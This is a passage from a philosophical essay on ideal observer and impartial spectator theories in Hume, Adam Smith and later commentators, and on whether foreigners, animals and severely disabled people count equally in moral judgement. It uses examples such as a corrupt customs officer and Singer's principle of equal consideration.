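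Kawall replies that people need only predict an ideal observer's reactions, not take up the observer's position. We can predict how a bat will react without being able to navigate by echoes. The theory is also an account of what makes a verdict right, and it does not require anyone to imagine being omniscient. People can use any reliable method, such as talking to others who may notice their prejudices. They can also learn from admirable people. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who founded a house in New York in 1933 for homeless people and others struggling through the Depression. If someone so well informed and virtuous took the suffering of the poor seriously, he argues, an ideal observer probably would too.

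Kawall shows that we can know some of an ideal observer's verdicts. We can be confident, for instance, that the observer would condemn torture. But people seldom need a standard to settle whether torture is wrong. They need one where they disagree, and there they often also disagree about the effects of someone's conduct or about whom to admire. Pascal's admirers, for example, also thought they had an exemplary person to learn from.

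Sayre-McCord credits the philosopher Simon Blackburn with another way to make the observer more predictable, which is to let the observer respond to the usual consequences of a type of character. The crimes of the baby the midwife saved would then no longer count. The observer would still consider everyone that type of character affects, however remote, so the change would remove only one of the differences from Hume's spectator.

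Hume's standard is easier to use than Firth's, but a critic has more reason to question its authority. If the midwife washes newborn babies with a lotion that slowly damages their eyesight, and nobody has noticed, her neighbours may all approve of her methods from the common point of view. An ideal observer would not, so on Firth's theory there is a clear sense in which the whole village is wrong. Hume can reply that the villagers would change their minds if they learned the facts. But this reply does not work if they know about a harm and disregard it because it falls on people who have no dealings with her.

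Sayre-McCord expects this complaint from anyone who believes that pleasure and pain matter wherever they occur. He answers that such critics must explain why we should care about those with whom we have no sympathy. That is a fair demand, but it does not show that the narrower verdict is correct. He also compares the moral standard to the standard for colour. People had good reasons to settle on how things look to normally sighted observers in daylight, but they might change this standard if they evolved to see ultraviolet light. By the same reasoning, someone whose interests the moral standard leaves out could ask the others to adopt a different one, and the others could not refuse merely because their present standard is convenient.

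### The critics in "Of the Standard of Taste"

Hume later described judges who are far from ordinary. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he rejects the view that all tastes are equally good, which rests on the idea that a feeling represents nothing outside itself and so cannot be mistaken. He replies that nobody believes this when two writers are very unequal. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would be as absurd, he says, as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. If some tastes are better than others, something must make them better, and Hume lists five qualifications of a good critic.

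The first is delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient of a work. Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

Critics also need practice, since a first reading is hurried and confused, and even an experienced reader should go through an important work more than once. They need to compare works, because people who have seen only crude paintings will admire them. To be free from prejudice, they have to forget any friendship or quarrel with the author and, when judging an old speech, put themselves in the position of its original audience. Lastly, they need good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together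 and serve its purpose.

Hume says that the "joint verdict" of critics with all five qualifications is the true standard of taste. The story of the wine suggests why he wants a joint verdict. Neither kinsman tasted both the leather and the iron, so only together could they describe the wine completely. Hume admits that qualified critics are rare and may be hard to recognise. But he thinks that whether someone has these qualifications is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

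Even good critics will sometimes disagree. Hume says a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. These preferences come from differences of temperament that are nobody's fault, and he thinks there is no standard for choosing between them. He also excuses readers for preferring the customs of their own country.

Hume is less tolerant about morals. If an ancient poet describes cruelty without condemning it, Hume counts this as a real defect in the poem, and he says a man who is confident of his moral standard should not give it up to please any writer. But he has just asked critics to set aside the prejudices of their own age. The confident man's moral standard may also be a prejudice he picked up from his age, and Hume does not explain how the man could tell.

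### Sympathy first, then discussion

Ben-Moshe uses these critics as a partial model for the moral judge, but he does not think moral judges have to be rare. In the first of his two stages, spectators sympathise with at least some of the people in at least some of the person's circles, such as family, friends and colleagues. Anyone who does this can take part in the second stage, where they pool what they have learned and correct one another by reasoning together.

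To judge the joiner, for example, one spectator might get to know his apprentices and another his customers and his wife. Each learns some of the effects of his character and becomes calmer and more impartial by attending to interests other than their own. In the second stage, they exchange what they know, so the one who knows the apprentices learns that the joiner's chairs never break. They also compare their reactions, which helps each correct for caring more about people who are closer to them.

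For Ben-Moshe, the standard of virtue is the verdict that spectators would reach if they had complete and unbiased knowledge of how a person's character affects everyone in all of that person's circles. No single spectator is likely to reach that verdict, but discussion can bring them closer to it, and their provisional judgements are good enough for everyday purposes. He calls this a modest ideal observer theory. It is more demanding than Sayre-McCord would allow, but its spectators consider only the people with whom the person being judged actually deals, while Firth's observer considers everyone.

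Ben-Moshe also responds to the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why the reactions of idealised judges should have any special standing. If virtue existed independently of anyone's reactions, we would want well-informed judges for the same reason that we want accurate thermometers. But if the judges' reactions are what make a trait a virtue, it is unclear why informed reactions should count for more than ignorant ones. Ben-Moshe answers that people already treat their moral judgements as fallible and try to improve them by learning more and correcting for bias. His ideal is the end point of that process, which is a good reason to prefer it to one that a philosopher has stipulated.

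Ben-Moshe does not claim that actual spectators will always agree, only that they would if they reached the ideal. Even this is doubtful, for the reason Brandt gave. Spectators who had all the facts and favoured neither village could still disagree about how much more weight to give misery than an equal benefit. If Ben-Moshe counts this difference as a bias, his ideal spectators will agree by definition, but actual spectators cannot tell which of them is biased.

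The boy from the despised family raises a different problem. Ben-Moshe says that the more spectators know about the members of a circle, the better they can allow for those members' prejudices. But the neighbours are annoyed that the joiner treats the boy fairly, so complete knowledge of how the joiner affects people would include their annoyance. The spectators can disregard it only if they think that annoyance of this kind should not count, which is a moral judgement they will not find among the facts about who gained and who lost.

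### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith gave a different account of the spectator in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Hume's spectators respond to the pleasure or benefit that a trait brings, while Smith's imagine what they would feel in the other person's situation. They sympathise with the person's actual feeling and approve of it if it matches the one they imagine, but not if it is much stronger.

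Harman mentions a man who is very upset about a scratch on his knee. If the man moans about it all through dinner and spoils the evening for his friends, Hume's spectator would sympathise with the friends, and with the man himself, who is suffering more than he needs to. Such fretfulness is neither useful nor agreeable to anyone, so the spectator disapproves. Smith's spectator can judge the man without considering his friends. This spectator imagines having the scratch, expects to feel a moment's sting, and disapproves because the man's misery is out of all proportion to it.

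If the man has instead just learned of his daughter's death, he spoils the evening just as much, and his grief does him no more good than his fretting did. Smith's spectator imagines losing a child, finds the grief fitting and approves of it. Hume's spectator would have to disapprove if only the feelings of the people at the table counted. But Hume can say that such grief is a sign of parental affection, which usually does children a great deal of good. He then approves of the grief too, but for what it reveals about the man, whereas Smith approves of it as a response to the death.

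Harman thinks Smith's complaint about Hume's use of the word "sympathy" is merely verbal, because Hume can define his terms as he likes. But Harman still prefers the theory that Smith developed from this complaint. Smith's spectators do not add up pleasures and pains, and they put great value on self-control. People rarely imagine another person's pain as intensely as that person feels it, so anyone who wants sympathy for a stubbed toe learns not to shout about it for long. Spectators have learned the same restraint, and they expect it of others.

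Smith's spectator begins as an actual bystander. We see ourselves through the eyes of the people around us, but come to realise they may be badly informed or have something to gain. Ben-Moshe explains that we then imagine a bystander without these faults, because we want to deserve praise, not just receive it. Smith identifies this imagined spectator with conscience.

This helps Smith with a problem for ideal observer theories that Taliaferro describes, which is that people may not care how a hypothetical observer would react. According to Harman, Smith thinks that children first restrain themselves to win the sympathy of their parents and others, and gradually get into the habit of viewing their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. The approval and disapproval they then feel are their own. A woman who looks impartially at a plan to cheat her partner no longer wants to cheat him,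 whether or not she thinks anyone would disapprove.

Smith's spectators are no more certain to agree than Hume's. They learn from the people around them what a normal reaction is, so spectators from different countries may imagine different reactions to the same situation. Smith says that manners that would pass for very polite in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and he generally thinks that a nation's manners suit its circumstances. But he also describes the impartial spectator as "the representative of mankind". In Ben-Moshe's account, which combines the two ideas, people first form an impartial spectator for their own society, who applies its standards fairly, and then a universal one, who can criticise those standards.

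Ben-Moshe illustrates the difference with slavery. In a society of slaveholders, a spectator who considers "all concerned" may consider only other slaveholders, because nobody there regards slaves as relevant parties. The universal spectator could be anyone, so Ben-Moshe thinks that "all concerned" must then mean everybody whom an action affects. This gives the right result, but a slaveholder could treat all the relevant parties impartially and still deny that his slaves are among them. To persuade him, one would have to show that the slaves' interests count, and telling him to be impartial does not show that.

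## Whose interests does Hume's standard count?

A slaveholder who is fair to everyone he considers relevant, but ignores his slaves, may be unbiased among the people he counts. If he has made a mistake, it is about who is relevant. Hume never settles in one place whose interests count. In the *Treatise*, the person judged always counts, but Hume describes the others variously as those who have "any commerce" with the person, those who have a "connexion" with him, those in the "narrow circle" where he moves, or those who meet him in any of "his relations in society". In Hume's day, "commerce" meant dealings of every sort, not only trade. Hume also writes of "the persons, affected by the qualities", and of the good of mankind.

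For many everyday traits, these descriptions pick out much the same people. A cheerful innkeeper cheers her guests, servants and family, all of whom deal with her. The descriptions pick out different people when someone affects those he never meets. When the sea captain carelessly fouls the waters of a distant port, he affects the fishermen there, but they have no commerce with him.

### How the circle grows with the role

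A narrow circle can still contain many people. Ben-Moshe points out that one of a ruler's circles contains all the citizens of the country. A father's bad temper mostly harms his household, but if he becomes a minister and loses his temper with foreign ambassadors, the whole country may suffer.

The people whose interests count can also vary with the trait. *Morality with Humean foundations* (Erwin, 2008) describes Kate Abramson's reading of Hume, on which a spectator sympathises with the people whom a trait usually and directly affects. Loyalty usually affects fewer people than charity does, and some traits could affect all of humanity. Abramson asks about usual effects because a person's actual companions may be unusual. A witty man's jokes may only pain his dull friends, but we don't conclude that wit is a vice.

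Erwin objects to ignoring the person's actual surroundings and imagining how the trait would affect the people around anyone who had it, because some traits have different effects in different societies and may have no usual effect independent of a particular society. Bluntness, for example, might save time in one country and end friendships in another, so a spectator who doesn't know where a blunt man lives cannot tell whether to approve of his bluntness.

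### A generous customs officer

Suppose a customs officer in a seaport pays for his nephew's schooling, lends money to colleagues who fall ill and gives the best dinners in town. He gets the money by overcharging travellers from other counties, who don't know the proper duty and will never come back, and by taking bribes to pass spoiled grain, which sickens people in inland villages he has never visited.

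If his circle contains only his family, friends and colleagues, everyone in it gains from him. He is "serviceable and useful within his sphere", as Hume puts it, so a spectator who considers only that circle will approve of him.

But Hume's reason for confining our view to the narrow circle does not support this verdict. He thinks we do so because people's generosity is limited and we don't expect the impossible of them. That explains why we don't blame the officer for failing to send a stranger's nephew to school, but not why we should overlook what he takes from strangers. He can leave them alone without any generosity, just by charging the right duty and turning away bad grain.

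Collier (2010), in *Hume's Theory of Moral Imagination*, separates care from sympathy, which the phrase "narrow circle" tends to confuse. In Hume's view, we care only about those close to us, yet the moral point of view often requires us to sympathise with distant strangers. Collier reconciles these claims by distinguishing the sympathy that makes us mirror the emotions of people we see in distress from a "cognitive" sympathy that lets us enter into the suffering of people far away. On this account, a spectator can sympathise with the villagers without caring about them as one cares about a sick friend.

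In the paragraph that mentions the narrow circle, Hume describes the people whose interests count as those with an "immediate connexion or intercourse" with the person judged. The travellers hand the officer their money, so they surely qualify. The villagers do not, at least on an ordinary understanding of "immediate".

Hume calls a character perfect if there is no relation of life in which I could not wish to stand to the person. This test also supports counting the travellers. Hume's own examples are lasting relations, such as friend, master and husband, but being a stranger at this man's counter is also a relation, and nobody would wish to stand in it. The villagers might count because the grain inspector's job is to protect whoever eats the grain, so they depend on him even though they have never met him. The fishermen could not make the same claim on the captain, because looking after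 them is not part of his job.

Hume says that we do not consider whether the people affected are "our acquaintance or strangers". This seems to include everyone, but it does not establish that people who are strangers to the officer also count. "Our" refers to the spectator, so Hume is telling spectators to ignore how close the victims are to them. Just before this, he says that we judge a person by his influence on those who have dealings with him.

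| Who counts | Travellers he overcharges | Villagers who eat the grain |
|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and colleagues | No | No |
| Anyone who deals with him directly | Yes | No |
| Anyone who stands in a relation of life to him | Yes | Perhaps, because of his office |
| Anyone his conduct affects | Yes | Yes |
| Society as a whole | Yes | Yes |

When Hume discusses particular vices, he usually takes one of the wider views. He says our pity for the "miserable sufferers" of cruelty turns into hatred of the cruel person, without asking whether the sufferers belonged to that person's circle. The critics of military heroes he describes take into account the inhabitants of whole provinces. He also warns that courage and ambition without benevolence make only "a tyrant and public robber". So he would almost certainly have condemned the officer. But he thinks benevolence gives a "just direction"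 to a person's other qualities, and here the officer's tenderness towards his nephew is part of the reason he robs people.

On Abramson's reading, whose interests we count depends on which trait we are judging. If we are judging the officer's generosity, we count his nephew and his colleagues, whom it directly affects, and we approve. If we are judging his dishonesty, we count the travellers and disapprove. Both verdicts could be right, since a man can be a kind uncle and a dishonest official. However, his friends may say that he has only one trait, that he looks after his own, and that cheating is just how he does it. They would then count the people who benefit from that trait and treat the harm to the travellers as a side effect.

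### Why justice widens the count

Hume's account of justice contains a better reply to these friends. Suppose an honest officer replaces the corrupt one. A widow lands with a few casks of wine to sell for her rent. The duty leaves her short of the rent, the officer is miserable about charging it, and the government will waste the money. Nobody involved seems better off. A spectator who sympathised only with the people the officer deals with would wish he had let her through without paying.

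Yet we approve of his honesty, because for Hume the benefit of an artificial virtue comes from the whole scheme. If officers set charges out of pity or friendship, the port would soon collect very little, and merchants could not predict what they would owe. Our approval of the officer must therefore come from sympathy with everyone who benefits from the scheme, most of whom he will never meet.

In the *Enquiry*, as Taylor recounts, Hume compares the good that benevolence does to a wall and the good that justice does to a vault. Each stone adds to a wall, just as each kind act usually helps somebody. In a vault, each stone would fall without the others to hold it up.

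Taylor also traces how justice changes people's sympathies. Hume thinks that before there are rules of property, people's "natural uncultivated ideas of morality" support their partiality instead of correcting it. People want goods for their family and friends, and think well of those who provide them. The officer's friends still judge him in this way. People then adopt rules of property out of self-interest, because their own possessions are safer if everyone leaves other people's alone. Once the rules are in place, people notice the harm when others break them, and sympathise with the victims even if they have lost nothing themselves. The rules create a public interest, shared by everyone they cover.

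The travellers and the villagers live under the same rules as the officer's friends, so on this account their interests count whether or not they belong to his circle. The officer's cheating is also worse than a private injury. Taylor explains that when someone breaks a rule of justice, we sympathise with the victim and also condemn a wrong to the public. Hume thinks that our sympathy for the particular victim does much to sustain our concern for the general good. We need that support because, as he admits in the *Treatise*, particular things affect the imagination more than general ones. We can picture one sick villager more easily than the advantages of honest inspection.

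Justice makes more people's interests count, but only as far as its rules extend. If the law let officers charge travellers double, the officer could do so without breaking any rule. A spectator could still ask whether the law was useful, but would again have to decide to whom. Hume also excludes from justice any creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, though he thinks we should treat them gently.

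### Outsiders who go unheard

Even if the travellers count in principle, the people judging the officer may never think about them. Kelly (2004), in *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy*, argues that this is a serious problem for Louis Loeb's reading of Hume. On that reading, moral judgements are justified if they come from ways of judging that tend to produce stable judgements, and we correct our sympathies because it is uncomfortable when they conflict. Kelly objects that people who feel no conflict would then have no reason to correct their sympathies.

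The officer's town could easily be like this. The townspeople enjoy his dinners, the travellers have gone home, and nobody contradicts the general opinion that he is a fine man. That opinion might remain stable for years.

Kelly gives three real examples. Wartime propaganda can prevent people from seeing how much their enemies resemble them. Most people know little about convicted felons except their crimes, so they have little sympathy for what happens to them in prison. When a rich suburb bans high-density housing to protect its residents' way of life, the poorer families it keeps out have no vote there, and the residents may never consider how the ban affects those families' schooling. Kelly thinks none of these cases has to involve an obvious factual mistake.

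Loeb has some answers, which Kelly sets out fairly. Ordinary life brings most people into contact with differences of opinion, and beliefs that rest on dogma tend to clash with experience. Stability alone also doesn't justify an opinion, since the opinion may come from a way of judging that usually produces unstable ones. Kelly replies that ignorance, prejudice and nationalism can themselves be very stable. Loeb answered her and two other critics in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look* (2004).

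Kelly considers whether Korsgaard's reading would help, because it gives reflection a larger role. Townspeople who reflected might notice that the travellers resemble people they already care about, and might sympathise with the travellers' families and neighbours. But Kelly finds no compelling evidence that Hume thinks our moral sense prompts us to reflect like this when nothing is troubling us.

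Kelly slightly understates the evidence. Just after mentioning the narrow circle, Hume says that we "readily extend" our concern to cases that resemble those close to us. Someone whose own cousin had been cheated at another port might well think of the travellers unprompted. But they would first have to notice the resemblance, and Kelly's examples are mostly of people who don't.

### From the circle to mankind

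In the *Enquiry*, Hume no longer mentions the narrow circle. He says that when we call someone vicious, we mean that they have qualities "whose tendency is pernicious to society". Taylor quotes Hume's advice to settle disputes about duty by finding out "the true interests of mankind". On this standard, the officer is clearly vicious, whether or not the villagers ever had any dealings with him.

Hume may have changed his mind, or only his wording. Baier (2006), in *How Wide Is Hume's Circle?*, denies that he ever made the narrow circle a general standard. The phrase "narrow circle" occurs in a section on goodness and benevolence, which Hume begins by saying he has already dealt with greatness. Baier argues that we need the circle only to judge whether someone is good in the limited sense of being kind and generous to those they encounter, including needy people in their own community. On her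 reading, we cannot use it to judge courage, prudence or justice. She also notes that Hume writes of "points of view" in the plural, so different virtues may require us to sympathise with circles of different widths.

Baier is probably right about the word "narrow". But Hume also has a more general restriction, to people connected with the person judged, and it is less clear that he applies this one only to goodness. He states it in his argument by elimination for the common point of view, just after listing all four sources of approval. So the *Treatise* still gives readers some reason to look mainly at the people around a person, even for virtues other than kindness.

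Other commentators approach the change through Hume's use of "humanity". Ben-Moshe cites a 2001 article in which Abramson identifies humanity with the "extensive sympathy" of the *Treatise*. If she is right, Hume's standard covers the same people in both books. This fits his frequent references in the *Treatise* to the good of mankind. He also denies there that people have any "love of mankind, merely as such", but he could consistently do so because we can sympathise with strangers without loving them.

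Taylor sees a larger change. She thinks that humanity in the *Enquiry* is a distinct moral feeling, a concern for how useful and harmful traits affect people's happiness. Unlike the immediate pleasure we take in someone's wit or daring, it requires us to work out what a trait does before we can respond to its usefulness. A guest at one of the officer's dinners might find him delightful straight away, but could disapprove of him only after learning where the money came from and thinking about the people who lost it. Debes (2007) also discusses the relation between humanity and sympathy in *Humanity, sympathy and the puzzle of Hume's second enquiry*.

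Whichever account is right, "useful to society" does not settle who counts, because people can disagree about which society is meant. If the officer spent his takings on a new harbour wall, he might be very useful to his own county but not to the travellers' counties, which would have paid for it. "Mankind" removes this ambiguity, at least among human beings, but Hume uses both words without explaining how they are related.

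### Whose pleasures move us, and whose should

In both books, Hume mainly describes whose pleasures and pains move a spectator. When he says in the *Treatise* that the interests of the person judged and of those connected with that person "alone produce" the moral feeling, he is making a claim about what causes approval. That claim could be true even if we ought to consider other people's interests too.

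A visitor might have no stake in the officer's conduct, know exactly what he does to the villagers and feel nothing for them. Hume can say that such a visitor is unusual, since most people feel at least a faint sympathy with anyone who suffers. He can add that the villagers would dispute the visitor's praise of the officer, and that the two sides could not converse on reasonable terms until the visitor took the villagers' illness into account. But the visitor may not want to converse with them. And if who counts depended on how far people's sympathy extends, people who lost their sympathy for the villagers would also lose their reason to count them.

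Hume himself complained that writers on morality pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. To show that the visitor ought to count the villagers' interests, Hume would have to explain why the sympathy most people feel has any authority over someone who does not feel it.

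## Should foreigners, animals and future people count equally?

The villagers whom the customs officer sickens could make trouble for him if they found out where the bad grain came from. In *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so much weaker than we are in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. Hume says that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they could keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

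Hume thinks we would owe no duties of justice to rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, because rules of justice get their merit from being useful and would be useless in this case. He says our dealings with them could not be called society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Baier (1980) points out in *Hume on Resentment* that he still describes their position in words that sound social, such as command, obedience and possession. On her reading, the members of a true society are roughly equal, and their interests help to determine the conventions that create duties of justice.

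Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He also mentions two groups of people. Europeans felt so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine these people were in the same position, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In many nations, men have reduced women to something like slavery and deprived them of all property. Men are strong enough to maintain this "severe tyranny" if they unite, but Hume thinks women can usually break the men's alliance by charm and persuasion.

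Hume evidently disapproves of how Europeans treated "Indians" and how men treated women. He says the Europeans only imagined that they were so superior that justice did not apply, and he calls men's power over women a tyranny, which he would not do if he thought it fair. But he explains women's rights by their ability to influence men, and this does not help a woman whose husband is indifferent to her charms.

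Hume's account of foreigners follows the same pattern. Rules of justice begin within a family, spread to a society of several families, and lose their force "when carried one step farther". If societies start to deal with each other for mutual advantage, justice extends to both. The fishermen whose waters the sea captain fouls would have a claim of justice against him if their port traded with his. If they had nothing to sell and no way to hit back, they could appeal only to his humanity.

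### Does justice depend on power?

Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, objects to this idea's influence on John Rawls. Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society for mutual advantage, without knowing their own wealth, race or sex. Following Hume, he assumes that these people are roughly equal in power and ability. He also assumes that they can all cooperate fully throughout their lives, and leaves the needs of people with severe disabilities to legislators at a later stage. Nussbaum argues that he cannot give a satisfactory account of justice for disabled people, foreigners or animals.

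One of Nussbaum's examples is Sesha, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and hugs her parents, but who will never walk, talk or read. Other people will always have to wash, dress and feed her. If people cooperate only to gain from one another, they have no reason to think of Sesha when they choose their principles. Nussbaum agrees that many disabled people contribute a great deal when society lets them, but she doesn't think this fixes the theory, because Sesha's claim to care would still depend on what she could produce. Dependence like hers is common, since everyone begins life as a baby and many people need similar care at the end of their lives.

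In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Brian Barry (1989) makes a related criticism of Hume himself. He grants that Hume's theory explains very well when people actually restrain themselves. It accounts for victors enslaving the people they conquer, settlers almost exterminating the native peoples of North America and Australia, and the way human beings treat animals. But Barry denies that a theory of when restraint is advantageous is a theory of justice. According to the London Review of Books' *Someone Else's Shoes*, he finds two arguments for justice in both Hume and Rawls, only one of which is the argument from mutual advantage.

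Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, replies to both critics that Hume does not build mutual advantage into the conditions in which justice applies. Hope also suggests, as reported in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015), that Hume rules out such a great imbalance of power between human beings by imagining a separate species. This reading might protect colonised peoples, who can resent their treatment and often resist it. It is less convincing for Sesha, who cannot make anyone feel the effects of her resentment.

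A defender could also say that Hume is only describing where rules of justice come from, but he goes further when he says that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards these creatures. "Properly speaking" narrows the claim somewhat, because Hume uses "justice" mainly for rules about property and promises, and a horse loses little by having no property rights. But his imaginary creatures can reason, and they might badly want to keep the food they had stored for the winter.

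Hume's argument also has a gap where he calls justice useless. He says that "no inconvenience ever results" from our power over the creatures, but he can only mean no inconvenience to us, since losing their winter food would be very inconvenient for them. People may first adopt rules of property out of self-interest, but Hume thinks spectators approve of those rules out of sympathy with everyone who benefits. The creatures' weakness explains why their masters would never bother to make a rule in their favour, but not why a spectator who sympathised with the creatures would be content without one.

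### Protection by humanity alone

Hume's theory allows such a spectator to sympathise widely. Explaining why he esteems a stranger who is good at business, Hume says that the man's happiness concerns him no more than that "of every human, and indeed of every sensible creature", meaning every creature able to feel. Rico Vitz finds strong evidence in the *Treatise* that benevolence, too, can extend to any conscious being, including animals. Michael-John Turp builds an approach to animal ethics on our sympathetic responses to animal minds and the conditions under which judgements based on those responses are correct.

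Zagorac accepts that humanity is better than no protection, but doubts that it is enough. People may feel for distant strangers while acting mostly to help those around them, and Hume does not call them vicious for that. Even close to home, they can feel humane without doing anything. Humanity as Hume describes it also gives no guidance on which interests of the weak we should consider. On Zagorac's reading, it never requires us to protect interests that conflict with our own, so a kind master might feed the creatures well and still take their land.

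Humanity can be overbearing as well. Zagorac describes an example from Michael Ridge, another writer on Hume, in which people on a spaceship discover rational beings whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The beings know this but refuse to leave, so the visitors, sure that they are helping, take them by force to a planet where they will live just as well. The visitors may be acting from humanity, but if the beings had a right to decide for themselves, their refusal would be a reason to leave them where they are.

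The weak might sometimes gain such rights. Zagorac observes that Hume's conventions can change, either because a group finds a way to make its resentment felt or because the strong come to see a public interest in protecting that group. But a group that can make its resentment felt is no longer powerless, and one that can't still depends on what the strong decide.

### From feeling to equal consideration

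Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher who thought that laws should aim at the greatest happiness, instead counts any creature that can suffer. In a note in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he compares the treatment of animals with slavery. He hopes that people will one day see that the number of someone's legs is as poor a reason for abandoning them to a tormentor as the colour of their skin. He also rejects reason and speech as the dividing line, because he thinks a grown horse has more of both than a newborn baby.

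The Australian philosopher Peter Singer developed this into the principle of equal consideration of interests, most famously in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His argument has roughly five steps:

1. A being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does it no harm, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked.
2. If a being has interests, we must take them into account.
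3. Among human beings, we don't think that a toothache matters less because the sufferer is less intelligent or belongs to another race.
4. Any mental ability that all animals lack is also lacking in some human beings, such as babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities, yet we don't discount their pain.
5. So a like interest deserves equal weight, whatever the species of the being who has it.

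Equal consideration does not mean equal treatment. Singer remarks that a slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, which has thicker skin. The principle applies when the pain is the same, so we would have to compare slapping the baby with hitting the horse with a heavy stick.

The first two steps show that a hen's suffering counts for something, at least if we already accept that suffering matters. They don't show that it counts as much as ours. Suppose that keeping a hen in a tiny cage causes her 50 units of harm over her lifetime, while the cheaper eggs give the people who eat them 2 units of benefit. If her suffering has a weight of *w* compared with theirs, the cage does more harm than good whenever 50*w* is more than 2, which means whenever *w* is above 0.04. Someone who gave her suffering a tenth of the weight of a person's would still have to condemn the cage. But if a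 painful experiment caused animals 50 units of harm and produced a medicine that gave human patients 40 units of benefit, it would do more harm than good only if *w* were above 0.8. Whether to condemn the experiment therefore depends heavily on whether animals' interests count equally with similar human interests.

Barry makes a similar point about Singer. He thinks many of the practices Singer describes are plainly wrong, and that giving animals' interests almost any weight is enough to condemn those practices. But he finds Singer's own principle far too strong, because he takes it to impose a universal duty to produce the greatest total benefit, which would be controversial even among human beings. A judge could give like interests equal weight without accepting that duty, so Barry's is a better objection to Singer's wider theory than to the fifth step.

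The third and fourth steps have to establish equality, and they rely on consistency to do it. If I want you to care about my toothache because it hurts, I seem to have the same reason to care about anyone else's. I could answer that mine matters because it is mine, but you could say the same of yours, and we would not reach agreement. This is close to Hume's argument that people who judge from their private positions cannot converse on reasonable terms. But the need to converse gives human beings as a group no similar reason to count animals equally. If everyone agreed that pain matters more when a human being feels it, they could still discuss morals without difficulty, because animals take no part in the conversation and could not object.

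Imagining ourselves as animals doesn't help much either. Barry says that if bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, we already have a reason to condemn the sport. Adding that we would suffer if we were bears only raises puzzles about whether we could be bears.

Hume's correction for distance might help more. He tells spectators to disregard whether the people affected are countrymen or foreigners, which gives them a clear reason to weigh the foreign fishermen's losses like anyone else's, once those losses count at all. He gives no such instruction about species. Still, we sympathise less with a fish than with a dog partly because the fish looks less like us. If the fish feels less pain, weaker sympathy is appropriate. If it merely shows its pain in a way we find hard to read, a judge should correct for that, as for someone who lives far away. Nussbaum (2018) warns in *The Moral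 Status of Animals* that our interest in a comfortable way of life that depends on using animals easily corrupts sympathy. She thinks we need theories of justice to resist this.

### The case for unequal status

Many philosophers hold that human beings have a higher moral status than animals. Some arguments for this view are compatible with Singer's principle. A woman killed halfway through writing a novel loses a future she had planned, and a hen probably has no comparable plans to lose. If so, the woman has more at stake, and Singer can prefer to save her without discounting the hen's interests. Philosophers disagree about whether a human being's interest counts for more even when an animal has the same amount at stake.

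As Nussbaum explains Immanuel Kant's view, human beings have dignity because they can reason about morals, whereas things that exist only as part of nature have a price. Rawls thinks that everyone with the capacity for a sense of justice is entitled to equal justice. He says that animals probably are not entitled to it, though cruelty to them is wrong and we owe them compassion. It seems reasonable that people should have claims on us that a hen does not, because we can make promises to people, ask for their consent and hold them responsible.

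Shelly Kagan adds an argument about fairness in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). Many people think benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Mice have much less good in their lives than people do, so if mice had equal status, fairness would seem to require us to spend a great deal on improving their lives before we did anything more for most people. Kagan finds this unbelievable and concludes that mice have a lower status. One could instead deny that this kind of fairness applies between species.

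The hardest cases for unequal status are the human beings in Singer's fourth step. Rawls includes babies because they will normally develop a sense of justice. Barry asks why a representative could speak for a day-old baby in Rawls's imagined agreement but not for a monkey or a dog. One answer is the baby's potential, but this does not cover Sesha, who has no such potential. David Richards, whose theory resembles Rawls's, includes people with severe mental disabilities. He argues that any of us might have been born that way, whereas being an animal is not a matter of luck in the same sense. Barry replies that if it is an accident that he is not a slave girl at the court of Rameses II, it is equally an accident that he is not a corgi at the court of Elizabeth II.

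A defender of unequal status can say that belonging to the human species is what matters. This includes Sesha, Eva Kittay's daughter, who has severe cognitive disabilities, but it resembles the slaveholder's view that only members of his own group are relevant. The defence is least convincing for pain, which is bad because of how it feels. It is more convincing for claims such as the right to refuse a rescue, because refusing requires understanding the choice. But someone who can't understand the choice may need more protection, since others will decide for them.

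### Counting interests and hearing judgements

Slaveholders can judge fairly among themselves when nobody else takes part. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls this kind of procedure, in which people consult only the members of a particular group, such as a nation, closed impartiality. His main example is Rawls's imagined agreement. Under open impartiality, people also consult outsiders, as Adam Smith recommends when he tells us to view our conduct as a distant spectator would.

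Sen gives two reasons for listening to outsiders. Some have a stake in the decision, like the fishermen, and others, who have no stake, may notice a prejudice that everyone in the group shares. He borrows an example from Smith, who observed that the ancient Athenians killed unwanted babies and that even their philosophers accepted the practice because it was familiar. A visitor from a country without the custom might have questioned it.

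It is easy to run together whose interests count and whose judgement we hear, but they come apart in both directions.

| | Can join in the judging | Cannot join in the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stake | The foreign fishermen | The hen, Sesha, people born in 200 years |
| Has no stake | A visitor who questions a local custom | |

Hearing from more people does not guarantee that more interests will count. The slaveholder could consult slaveholders from five other countries, and they would all tell him that he was right. It is also not necessary, since a jury drawn from a single village could give full weight to the suffering of the village's horses. Outsiders are most useful when nobody inside has noticed the victims, as in the customs officer's town. Someone else has to represent the interests of those who can never speak, and other people have to check that the representative is not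 serving personal interests instead.

### What sympathy can do for the unborn

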